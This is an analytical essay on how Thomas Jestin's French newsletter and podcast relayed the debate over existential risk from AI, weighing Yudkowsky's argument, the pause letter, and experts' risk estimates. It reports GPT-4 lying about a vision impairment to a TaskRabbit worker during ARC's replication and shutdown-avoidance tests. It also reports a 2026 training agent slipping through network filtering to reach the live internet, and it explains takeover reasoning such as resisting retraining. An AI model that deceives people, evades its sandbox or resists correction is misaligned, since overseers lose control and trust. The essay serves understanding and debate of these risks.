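# Thomas Jestin's case for taking existential risk from AI seriously

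## Thomas Jestin, Parlons Futur and the first months of ChatGPT

Thomas Jestin is a French technology entrepreneur who writes the newsletter Parlons Futur ("Let's talk about the future") and hosts a podcast of the same name. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has used both to bring French speakers a debate, held mostly in English, about whether AI could one day kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. He mainly selects which scientists, executives and critics to feature, and occasionally adds a remark.

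Jestin's career is in business. According to The Org's profile *Thomas Jestin*, Jestin co-founded and ran KRDS, a digital agency that started in 2008. By late 2022, KRDS had offices in six countries between France and Asia, and Jestin, working from Singapore, had written more than 50 articles, many for French outlets such as Journal du Net, L'Express and Les Échos. YeldaAI's *Our Team* lists Jestin as a member of two think tanks, NXU and Live with AI, and as co-founder of YeldaAI, created in 2018 with Thomas Guenoux. The company makes "callbots", programs that answer the telephone in place of a customer-service agent, and advertises their replies as being as natural as ChatGPT's.

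Jestin therefore relays warnings about AI while selling it, which could make the warnings more or less credible. They might put customers off, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But talk of very powerful AI does no obvious harm to a company that sells callbots, which don't feature in extinction scenarios. Readers had little help in weighing this, because the biographical note at the foot of the newsletter between late 2022 and April 2023 named KRDS but not YeldaAI. In *The Economist tested both Google's Bard & ChatGPT*, an issue of February 2023, Jestin reported that a start-up's bot had haggled with the chat service of Comcast, a US internet provider, and saved an engineer $120 a year. He added in French that it would get comical once companies also automated their side of such conversations, which is YeldaAI's business.

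### How the newsletter works

Parlons Futur comes out at most once a week, and Jestin names its sections after parts of a meal. "L'apéro" contains short items, "À table !" contains longer summaries, and in "L'addition" (the bill) he asks readers to pass the email on. The newsletter covers technology, science, economics, geopolitics and defence in bullet points, and a warning about AI may appear a few lines from an item about a vegan egg. Jestin writes the linking sentences in French, but his sources are mostly English and he usually doesn't translate their words, so readers need both languages to follow the arguments.

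By autumn 2025 Parlons Futur also had a paid edition, which cost about as much as a coffee a week, the minimum that the publishing platform Substack allows. In *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1*, a free issue from that autumn, Jestin listed the summaries of long articles reserved for paying subscribers. One covered an essay by a former head of product safety at OpenAI on why not to trust the company's claims about erotic content.

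The podcast covers an equally wide range of subjects. The *Parlons Futur* episode list for April to July 2025 has five entries, 9 to 71 minutes long. One is about existential risk from AI, and the others are about humanoid robots, how to reach Mars, the war in Ukraine, and a supposed decline in human intelligence over 10,000 years. Jestin's notes to the AI episode, *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"* (2025), consist almost entirely of statements by and about other people.

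All this makes Jestin's own view hard to isolate. Quotation, summary and opinion run together in the same bullet points, and a headline may come from the newspaper or from Jestin. Choosing an item shows only that Jestin found it worth a reader's attention. The safest evidence is a remark marked "Thomas" or "Mon commentaire" (my comment), followed by unsigned asides in French. There are few of either, and they seldom concern catastrophe. In *Mouse has 2 biological dads*, the issue of April 2023, Jestin summarised a radio interview with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that AI would destroy jobs but create plenty of others, and pointed to YouTubers and influencers. Jestin replied at length, asking whether everyone could really become an influencer and arguing that people pushed out by new business models had so far tended to move to less productive sectors, or into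 hard and badly paid work such as warehouses and deliveries. LeCun had also said that nobody need fear even super-intelligent AI. Jestin did not comment on that claim, which could mean agreement, doubt or lack of time.

### Five terms

The people Jestin quotes use a handful of terms loosely, so it helps to define them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, plan a chemistry experiment and draft a legal appeal, each to a professional standard. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It would outmatch the best human physicist or general roughly as today's chess programs outmatch grandmasters.

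Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. A callbot told to keep calls short is misaligned if it learns to hang up on customers with difficult problems, because this shortens calls without helping those customers. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system, for example because it has copied itself onto machines that its owners cannot find. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed millions would not be one if societies later recovered.

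The worry about AI connects these terms in a series of claims. A system much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, might resist correction and succeed, and the loss of control might then be permanent. Each claim needs its own support, and much of what Jestin relayed in early 2023 bears on only one of them.

### Before ChatGPT, and just after

In *Gigantic floating city design*, an issue from around the week before ChatGPT's release, the danger Jestin saw in AI was still mostly that it could be wrong. He passed on a user's boast that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had basically replaced Google, and warned in French that such models cannot tell true from false. His example was Galactica, a model that Meta had built for scientists. It produced fake papers, some under real authors' names, and an encyclopedia-style history of bears in space. Meta withdrew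 it after three days.

The same issue covers Meta's announcement of Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private before each turn. Promises are not binding, so players have to judge who is bluffing and persuade others to cooperate. Cicero combined a planning engine with a dialogue component. Playing anonymously online, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. A Stanford professor joked on Twitter that there was nothing to see here, just an AI learning to plan world conquest, negotiate with humans "and then betray them". Jestin responded to the last phrase with "Trahir ? Pas encore en fait" (Betray? Not yet, actually). He followed this with an explanation in English, taken from the press coverage, that Cicero had strategically withheld information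 from other players but had not betrayed any of them.

The issue comes closest to a warning about what AI might become with the words "not yet". Its catastrophe story is about the climate, with several paragraphs on what could go wrong if a country sprayed aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

Parlons Futur did not become alarmist after ChatGPT's release. The February 2023 issue is mostly about uses, such as passing exams, writing and directing a short film in a weekend, and a professor's tips for better prompts, and it does not mention extinction. Asked what scared him most, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named revenge pornography made with open-source image generators. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, did raise the "control issue", meaning both people steering AI in a bad direction and people losing control of it. He called these valid debates about a long-term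 problem "not yet upon us".

A few weeks later, in *See what an AI just beat human at for the first time*, from early March 2023, he introduced a plan for AGI that Altman had published on OpenAI's website. Jestin called the plan "assez perché" (pretty far out), but said it deserved attention because the head of OpenAI was sharing it. Altman's position is a fair reason to read the plan, since he knew what his company was building, but it is not evidence that he was right, and he had an obvious interest in presenting OpenAI's work as momentous.

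In the parts of the plan that Jestin excerpted, Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. He said some people in the field thought such risks fictitious, but OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If it came early, there would be less computing power to speed up its successors, and slow improvement would leave time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe.

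Jestin also followed a link in Altman's text to an essay called *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* and listed its main claims. The first is that AI merely as able as the smartest people could be a threat, because it would be far cheaper to sustain than people are, so its numbers and resources could quickly rival those of human civilisation. The other three are that AI could be dangerous without bodies, that wide access to AI among companies and governments would not necessarily create a balance of power, and that people would not necessarily see a takeover coming in time to stop it. Jestin gives no reasons for these three in his bullet points, and a sceptic would want to know why, say, one company's AI systems would not keep another's in check.

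### The March 2023 issue

Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, and Jestin opened the next selection, *Superhuman*, by telling readers that "on est en train de changer d'ère" (we are entering a new era). Much of the issue supports that excitement. In January an American professor had bet that no AI would reliably score an A on his economics midterms before 2029; GPT-4 got one three months later. Other items concern misuse, the harm people might do with an AI that does what they ask. Someone had published fake news videos about Venezuela with a computer-generated presenter. GPT-4, working with other systems and without its guardrails, had found chemical compounds and ordered them, an ability OpenAI then blocked. Researchers with a drug-discovery tool had reversed its purpose to see what would happen, and within six hours it had generated nerve agents.

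Geoffrey Hinton, the British computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern machine learning, raises the possibility that AI might act against everyone. He told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. On AI trying to wipe out humanity, he said, "It's not inconceivable, that's all I'll say." The headline in *Superhuman* calls this "a Minor Risk", but in the quoted remarks Hinton only ruled out a probability of zero. He would later put figures on the risk. His shorter timeline is more substantial, because he is well placed to judge and had changed his mind, but it concerns when AGI might come, not what it would do.

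Hinton's more immediate worry was that a few governments or companies would gain enormous power from the technology. Jestin included that point in the March issue. The April issue has a fuller version of the interview, in which Hinton said it was reasonable to worry now about things that would not happen "in the next year or two". Jestin did not comment on the substance of Hinton's remarks in either issue.

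Gates gets much more room and is calmer. In an essay on his website, he recalled challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a system that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school pupils. He expected it to take two or three years. Within months, GPT had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave it the top mark. Gates ranked the experience with his first sight of a graphical interface in 1980, then discussed what AI might do for health workers in poor countries and for pupils struggling with mathematics. He wrote that AI could possibly run out of control, but that the problem was "no more urgent today than it was" before the recent advances. He thought strong AI, his term for AGI and beyond, might be a decade or a century away. In his view, the advances had not brought it substantially closer, because AI still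 did not control the physical world and could not set its own goals.

Gates acknowledged the danger. He wrote that superintelligent AI was coming, that it would probably be able to set its own goals, and that those goals might conflict with humanity's interests. He and Hinton disagreed about what the preceding months had shown. Gates was hardly neutral. He had told Forbes in February that he spent perhaps a tenth of his time with Microsoft's product teams, and Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI. His argument still has to be judged on its merits, and a high mark in biology does not refute it, since he had seen the mark and drawn the opposite conclusion. Jestin printed both men's views without choosing between them.

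Researchers at Microsoft made a bolder claim than Gates. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* they reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, often at close to human level. They thought it could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Jestin's item calls the paper "extraordinary", then presents a long objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus thought the claim silly because it was open to any interpretation. GPT-4 still made things up, was unreliable and could not plan complex tasks, as the researchers admitted. And because OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data, outside scientists could not check what its scores meant.

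Marcus has the better of this exchange under the definition of AGI given above. A system that cannot plan reliably does not match people at most intellectual work, and describing it as "incomplete" concedes this. But his objection is not reassuring. He complained that Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing powerful, unreliable systems with no clear measure of their safety, and he wanted transparency or, failing that, consideration of "shutting these projects down". Someone can doubt that AGI is near and still think the present course reckless. Jestin's long quotation from Marcus gave readers this position, which the usual split between believers and sceptics leaves out.

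The last of these items reports an experiment directly relevant to loss of control. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded in 2021 by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. ARC wanted to know whether the model could make high-level plans, copy itself, acquire resources, hide on a server and carry out phishing attacks. A language model only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that ran the code it wrote, returned the results, let it reason step by step and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to see whether this system, running on a cloud service with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to remove.

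OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down". The finding was preliminary and came from one set-up, in which ARC had not trained the model specially for these tasks, so someone more determined might have got more out of it. Still, GPT-4 did poorly on exactly the abilities that the takeover argument requires, and in March 2023 this result was better evidence than anybody's intuition.

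One episode in the test suggested otherwise. ARC got GPT-4 to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal what it was, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. The Ars Technica account that Jestin summarised leaves unclear how much ARC's staff steered the exchange, and a single lie told to complete an assigned task is far from a bid for power. But the episode does show how a program without a body can get something done in the physical world by asking a person to do it, which weakens one of Gates's two reasons for calm. The test did not address his other reason, that AI could not set its own goals, because ARC had supplied the goal.

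The item also mentions Cicero. Four months earlier, Jestin had responded "not yet" to the fact that Cicero had betrayed no one, but he adds no such aside here. The only comment signed "Thomas" in the issue defends Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT. By April, however, Jestin had devoted a podcast episode to Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that a super-intelligent AI would mean the end of humanity, and was grouping people in the field by their views on an open letter that asked laboratories to pause.

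## Spring 2023: Yudkowsky's argument and the dispute over a pause

Jestin titled the episode "Une super IA signifie-t-elle la fin de l'humanité ?" (Does a super-AI mean the end of humanity?) and presented it in the subtitle as a summary of Yudkowsky's thesis. The title doesn't give Jestin's own answer or show which of Yudkowsky's reasons he covered. In *Mouse has 2 biological dads*, the April 2023 issue, he introduced Yudkowsky as the pioneer of alignment research and as one of "les plus radicaux" (the most radical). He then quoted an essay Yudkowsky had written for TIME and pointed readers to the episode.

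The quotation includes a condition that the episode title omits. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He kept the condition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In passages quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they predict that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with techniques and knowledge like today's. They add that "the situation is not hopeless", because people can still prevent it. Someone could accept all this and still think that safe superintelligence will be possible one day.

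### The argument step by step

The argument starts with how developers make these systems. Soares describes modern AI as "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing down its goals, and they get whatever internal drives happen to produce that behaviour. Suppose a company trains a very capable callbot by rewarding it when callers sound pleased. The engineers want it to solve people's problems, but it may develop a drive to hear pleased voices instead. As long as solving problems is the easiest way to hear them, its ordinary work will look the same either way.

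A reader on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, argued that a superintelligent callbot could understand what its makers meant without wanting the same thing. The reader gave an example that Yudkowsky also uses. Evolution shaped people to leave as many surviving children as possible, and people know this, but hardly anyone plans their life around it. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers can inspect their products and correct them halfway, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky's side replies that engineers correct only the behaviour they see, and that a clever enough system might behave well because it knows they are watching.

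Experiments are needed to establish how often training goes wrong in this way. OpenAI has a strong incentive to say that it has the problem under control. Yet in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described keeping increasingly capable systems aligned as a challenge for the whole field, and warned of deception and of models that collect rewards without doing the intended task. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that developers cannot yet specify goals reliably, but not his much stronger view that they would almost certainly fail.

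Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as skill at finding means, which can serve almost any end, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis. He therefore rejects the suggestion that great intelligence brings good values with it, and that a callbot able to outthink everyone would see that pleased voices are a silly goal. Clever people with appalling aims make the thesis plausible, but it establishes only that a superintelligence could have strange goals. How likely such goals are still depends on how training works, since developers train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, which might pull the models' goals towards human ones.

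Yudkowsky expects a system with a strange goal to be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and energy, and very hard to reach once someone has switched the system off. The callbot could hear far more pleased voices by synthesising billions of them, which would take data centres and power stations, and it would need to stop its owners from retraining it. It could harm people without hating them, because they were in its way or using things it needed.

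Some goals give a system little reason to seek resources or protect itself. A system whose only goal is to finish one translation and then stop has little use for extra resources. Defenders of the argument answer that companies want agents that work for days, get around obstacles and take on the next job, and that even the translation system has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes. That reason could be weak if the system also aims to do what its users want. The worry therefore applies best to systems that single-mindedly pursue a goal with no natural limit.

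In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky compares a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He adds that an AI could act beyond the internet by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on request. The chess comparison favors his argument, because both players see the whole board and neither has to build anything, while real plans need experiments, factories and time. People also own the hardware and might have other AI systems on their side. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI can hire or deceive people, as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker, and that other systems with misdirected goals might have no reason to help humanity. People probably would lose if the gap in ability were as wide as he imagines, but it is less clear that such a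 gap would open before anyone noticed and reacted.

The last step concerns learning from failure, which is how engineers usually make things safe. Yudkowsky writes that getting anything right on the "first really critical try" is an extraordinary demand, and that if the first try with AI failed, nobody would survive to make a second. He says the field would shut down tomorrow if AI had to meet the standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars.

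Jestin's April issue contains a good answer to this, although he does not present it as one. Sam Altman expected many companies to release many models in quick succession. He knew no way to handle that except "iterating our way through it", learning early and limiting the situations in which people had one chance to get things right. Yudkowsky's side would say that practice on weak systems can mislead. A weak callbot with bad goals gains nothing by rebelling, so it behaves well, and its makers learn little about what a powerful one would do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when misaligned goals become visible. Altman's method could work if they appear early, while the systems are still easy to correct, but not if they appear only once a system can win.

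Each step is a real possibility, but Yudkowsky's confidence requires all of them to hold. In the same item, Jestin cites a survey in which about half the researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10 per cent.

### Jestin's map of the dispute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the pause letter a week before Yudkowsky's essay. By May more than 27,000 people had signed it, according to MIT Sloan. In a French conference presentation, Tronçon (2024) lists what the signatories requested besides a six-month pause, including dedicated regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research, and mocks these requests as "la liste du père Noël" (a Father Christmas list). Jestin quoted the request for a pause and the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs, non-human minds and loss of control, but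 left out the other requests.

Jestin announced the item in the issue's subtitle as "ces 4 clans s'opposent !" (these four clans are at odds), though he told readers he was simplifying. One clan contains signatories and people who held the same positions "sans le dire ouvertement" (without saying so openly). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, had signed. In the passage Jestin quotes, Bengio says that political manipulation is easy to predict, that harm from AI systems acting against their programmers' objectives is not, and that researchers should study both. Jestin says Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, had similar fears but had not signed.

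Hinton had similar fears, but he did not expect a pause. MIT Sloan reports him saying that stopping AI development might be rational but was naive and unlikely, because "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft". Hassabis is an odder choice, since he ran one of the laboratories that the signatories wanted to halt. Jestin's only evidence is the headline of a magazine profile in which Hassabis urges caution.

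The second clan puts present harms first. Jestin's March issue had described a split between "AI ethics" researchers, who often work on bias, and "AI safety" researchers, who often focus on existential risk. He now named the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. He explained that they had refused to sign the letter because it had too little about discrimination, privacy, inequality and environmental costs, and too much about distant risks "relevant de la science fiction" (belonging to science fiction). He added that in 2020 Google had blocked Gebru and Mitchell from publishing a paper that warned of abusive and discriminatory output from language models.

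This is accurate about their concerns, but it makes the dispute sound like one about how much attention each risk should get. The technology critic Paris Marx went further in *Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'* (2023), arguing that Hinton's talk of an imagined future distracts people from the harms AI is causing now. Adding a paragraph about bias would not have answered that objection. The French online review La Vie des idées (2025) placed the letter in a mythology of superintelligence that also includes the books of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Neither criticism refutes Yudkowsky, because a warning can distract people or resemble a myth and still be correct.

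Jestin gives only a sentence to people who think that further development will solve AI's problems and that the benefits are already immense while the risks remain low, and he names none of them. He is more generous to Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. But Jestin does not explain what Yudkowsky wanted instead, which a reader would want to know before deciding whether the argument is worth acting on. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. To prevent such runs, he wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

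Jestin lists OpenAI separately, as "assez ambivalent" (rather ambivalent), with good grounds. The company had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects should agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Altman admitted to being "a bit scared" and worried about disinformation and cyberattacks, yet he was building the technology and talking about redistributing up to $100 trillion of the wealth it would create. Altman also criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

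For a newsletter item written within weeks of the letter, Jestin's map is fair. It quotes people in their own words and includes critics whom a believer in AI catastrophe might have left out. But Jestin sorted people by their attitude to the letter, which confuses how dangerous they thought AI was with whether they thought a pause would help. Hinton, Hassabis and Altman all took the danger seriously without signing the letter. By the end of May all three had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't ask for a pause. Bengio was also among the more than 350 signatories, but Yann LeCun had not signed, according to *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in the New York Times.

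### Two broadcasts

LeCun is among those who trust further development. Jestin summarizes his half-hour interview on the radio station France Inter, in which LeCun called ChatGPT good engineering but "pas révolutionnaire" (not revolutionary). LeCun thought it obvious that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence at every level. He expected such systems to amplify people's intelligence, handle tedious paperwork and translate conversations in real time. He argued that governments should regulate uses where lives are at stake, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, but that a pause in research made no sense. He considered AI disruptive in the way the printing press had been, and thought more research was the best remedy for its problems.

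LeCun agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligence is coming. They disagree about whether it would do what people want, and Jestin's summary doesn't explain why LeCun is confident that it would. A printing press has no goals and cannot resist its owner, so comparing AI to one assumes that AI would do what people want, which is the point in dispute. Rules for cars and hospitals would also do little about a system that became dangerous during training, before anyone used it. Jestin raised neither problem, though he did cite figures in his reply on jobs, where he noted that 47 of the 50 most common American jobs in 2013 had existed for at least 60 years.

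Jestin was more combative about television. Another episode from that spring is called "Approximations et omissions dans le dernier C dans l'Air sur l'IA" (Inaccuracies and omissions in the latest C dans l'air on AI), after a daily discussion programme on French public television. He played extracts and commented on them, but the sound was so poor that he apologised in the newsletter and advised listeners to skip the extracts, since he summarised each one before responding. Unusually, the title states his own judgement. It shows that he thought French viewers were getting a poor account of AI, but it doesn't specify the omissions, so it doesn't establish that he wanted more about extinction.

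### Race dynamics

Hinton's remark about Google and Microsoft describes race dynamics, the pressure on companies or states to put speed before safety because rivals may get there first. Two laboratories might each be happy to spend six months on safety tests if the other did the same. But if each fears that its rival will use the time to win customers and researchers, both will skip the tests. An agreement that binds everyone would remove that fear, which is why the letter addressed all laboratories.

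Jestin cited plenty of material about this competitive pressure but did not develop the argument. He linked to a New York Times article headlined "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution" and listed harms from it, such as mass harassment and emotional attachment to chatbots. He quoted Altman's warning that other developers would not adopt OpenAI's safety limits. In March he had relayed an American professor's amazement that OpenAI, with 375 employees, was beating Google, with more than 150,000. A later issue, *World's largest aircraft*, reports that Google had postponed its Gemini model because it was struggling to match OpenAI. A reader could take that delay as welcome caution or as a sign of pressure to catch up, but Jestin presents it as business news.

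His map also leaves out a common political objection to a pause, that China would not stop. Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch argue in *AI Race* that the United States has to compete. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans did, but it calls this argument the opposite of persuasive.

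*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, questions the idea of an AI race. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", but his country gained no lasting dominance, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is similar, a delay would do little harm. If Yudkowsky is right, whoever finishes first dies along with everyone else. The case for racing is strongest if AI is powerful enough to give the winner a decisive lead and controllable enough for the winner to use it. Many people in the leading laboratories seem to believe something close to this. Jestin cites the New York Times's observation that Yudkowsky's writings helped lead to the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that many who share his fears think their understanding of the dangers makes them the best people to build the technology.

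### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory stopped training in response to the letter. Jestin had closed his item with a prediction from Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, that a pause would make little difference. Mostaque said nobody would start a training run bigger than GPT-4's for six to nine months anyway, because the necessary chips still had to be installed and tested.

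OpenAI did eventually pause some training, for its own reasons. In August 2026, after a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. New monitoring was using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it did not need to slow down.

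A second stop followed in September. Bernard Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects it with incidents from the summer. In one, agents posted freely available information from a financial regulator elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI gave a more specific reason in the report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for a search task, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Condon reports that the company expected it would have to "hit pause"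 again as other problems emerged.

The signatories of 2023 wanted every laboratory to stop for at least six months as a precaution, whereas OpenAI stopped alone and only after something had gone wrong. Its decision shows that a company can halt its most valuable work during a race, but not that its rivals will follow. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, Condon writes, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

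The September incident also bears on Yudkowsky's argument. An agent that was only trying to complete a search found wider access useful, a small example of how an ordinary goal can lead a system past its limits. OpenAI then had a second attempt, which Yudkowsky says will not exist when it matters, and used it to repair its controls, much as Altman had said a developer should. But OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It discovered the hole in its network restrictions only after an agent had gone through it.

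## 2024 to mid-2025: what leading researchers and company heads say

In October 2024 Jestin devoted a podcast episode to Sam Altman's remark, in an essay the month before, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though Altman added that it could take longer. The phrase is less precise than it sounds, since three thousand days from then would end in late 2032 and five thousand in mid-2038.

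The episode uses OpenAI's five-level scale of progress. Level one is chatbots, and level two is "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate. Level three is agents that can act for a user over several days, level four is "innovators" that help to invent things, and level five is systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. The scale measures only ability, so a company could reach level five with a system that nobody could correct or switch off.

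An episode from the first half of 2025 is titled "100 ans de progrès compressés en 10 ans ?" (A hundred years of progress compressed into ten?). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested, mostly as a hope, that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The philosopher William MacAskill had stressed the danger that governments would have only a decade to settle questions that would otherwise have taken a century. Altman's plan to learn from early mistakes also depends on the pace of progress, because it needs time between one model and the next.

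### The three-point case

Jestin made his most direct case for worrying about extinction in *AI existential risk; robot mille-pattes; moto volante; robot devient fou*, a newsletter issue from late spring 2025. Under the heading "Some quick reminders on AI existential risk", he gave three reasons in English:

1. The three most cited AI researchers of all time, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, are "vocally concerned", and one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50 per cent.
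2. The heads of the four leading AI companies have all acknowledged that the risk is real. A quotation from each follows.
3. Half of surveyed AI researchers believe the odds of extinction are in double digits.

The list became the description of a 12-minute podcast episode on 12 June. The episode's title attributes to the three researchers the view that AI is "un risque existentiel non négligeable" (a non-negligible existential risk). Jestin gives no probability of his own, and his case needs to support only the modest claim that the risk is non-negligible.

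### Who said more than 50 per cent

Hinton made the remark in a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, dates it to 2024. He immediately added that he didn't usually give that number, because other people thought the risk was lower, and that an estimate which took account of everyone he knew would be 10 to 20 per cent.

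Hinton's own reasoning leads him to the higher figure, but he thinks it sensible to believe the lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree. A list of several experts could reasonably use the higher figure, since the lower one already includes other people's opinions and would count them twice. But a reader who sees only "higher than 50%" will misjudge what Hinton usually tells the public.

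He has since repeated the lower range, but for different events. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". According to The Conversation, he gave the same range for human extinction within three decades. A takeover need not kill everyone, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing, and they are better read as a sign of a steady level of alarm.

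In 2023 Bengio put the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" at about 20 per cent. He assumed an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI would then act against humanity on a large scale, either on its own or at people's direction. His estimate therefore includes human misuse as well as loss of control.

Sutskever has not given a comparable number. In the statement on the book's website, made in 2023 when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody had a way to control it. A year later he left to found Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build a safe superintelligence, so he presumably thinks the problem can be solved.

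### Four quotations of different ages

Jestin does not date his four quotations from company heads, and two of them are old. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post of February 2015. Jestin labels him "CEO of OpenAI", but OpenAI did not exist until that December. Amodei said of AGI destroying humanity, "I can't see any reason in principle why that couldn't happen". The remark appears to come from a 2017 podcast interview, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. It is also a weak claim, since many disasters are possible in principle.

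The other two date from early 2024. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a New York Times podcast that the probability was "definitely non-zero" and that people should already be working on the problem. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said at a conference that he saw "some chance that it will end humanity" and probably agreed with Hinton on 10 or 20 per cent, but he thought a good outcome was more likely. In the interview that TechSpot reported, Hinton said he happened to agree with Musk, so their figures may not be two independent estimates.

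Jestin's second point is true, but the 2023 statement on extinction supports it better than the quotations he chose. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists all three of his researchers among the signatories, along with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were running their companies when they signed. Amodei had also estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a figure quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

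### What the researchers answered

The claim about "half" of researchers closely matches AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) responded. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

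Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad", at least a 10 per cent chance, which is the source of Jestin's "half" and "double-digit". The median answer was 5 per cent, and a quarter of them answered zero. "Extremely bad" can include outcomes other than extinction.

AI Impacts asked smaller groups more specific questions. One group's median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that progress in AI would wipe humanity out or leave it permanently powerless. Another group considered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. These answers would be inconsistent if they came from the same people, because the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Since different people answered the two questions, the discrepancy may be due to chance, or a vivid cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

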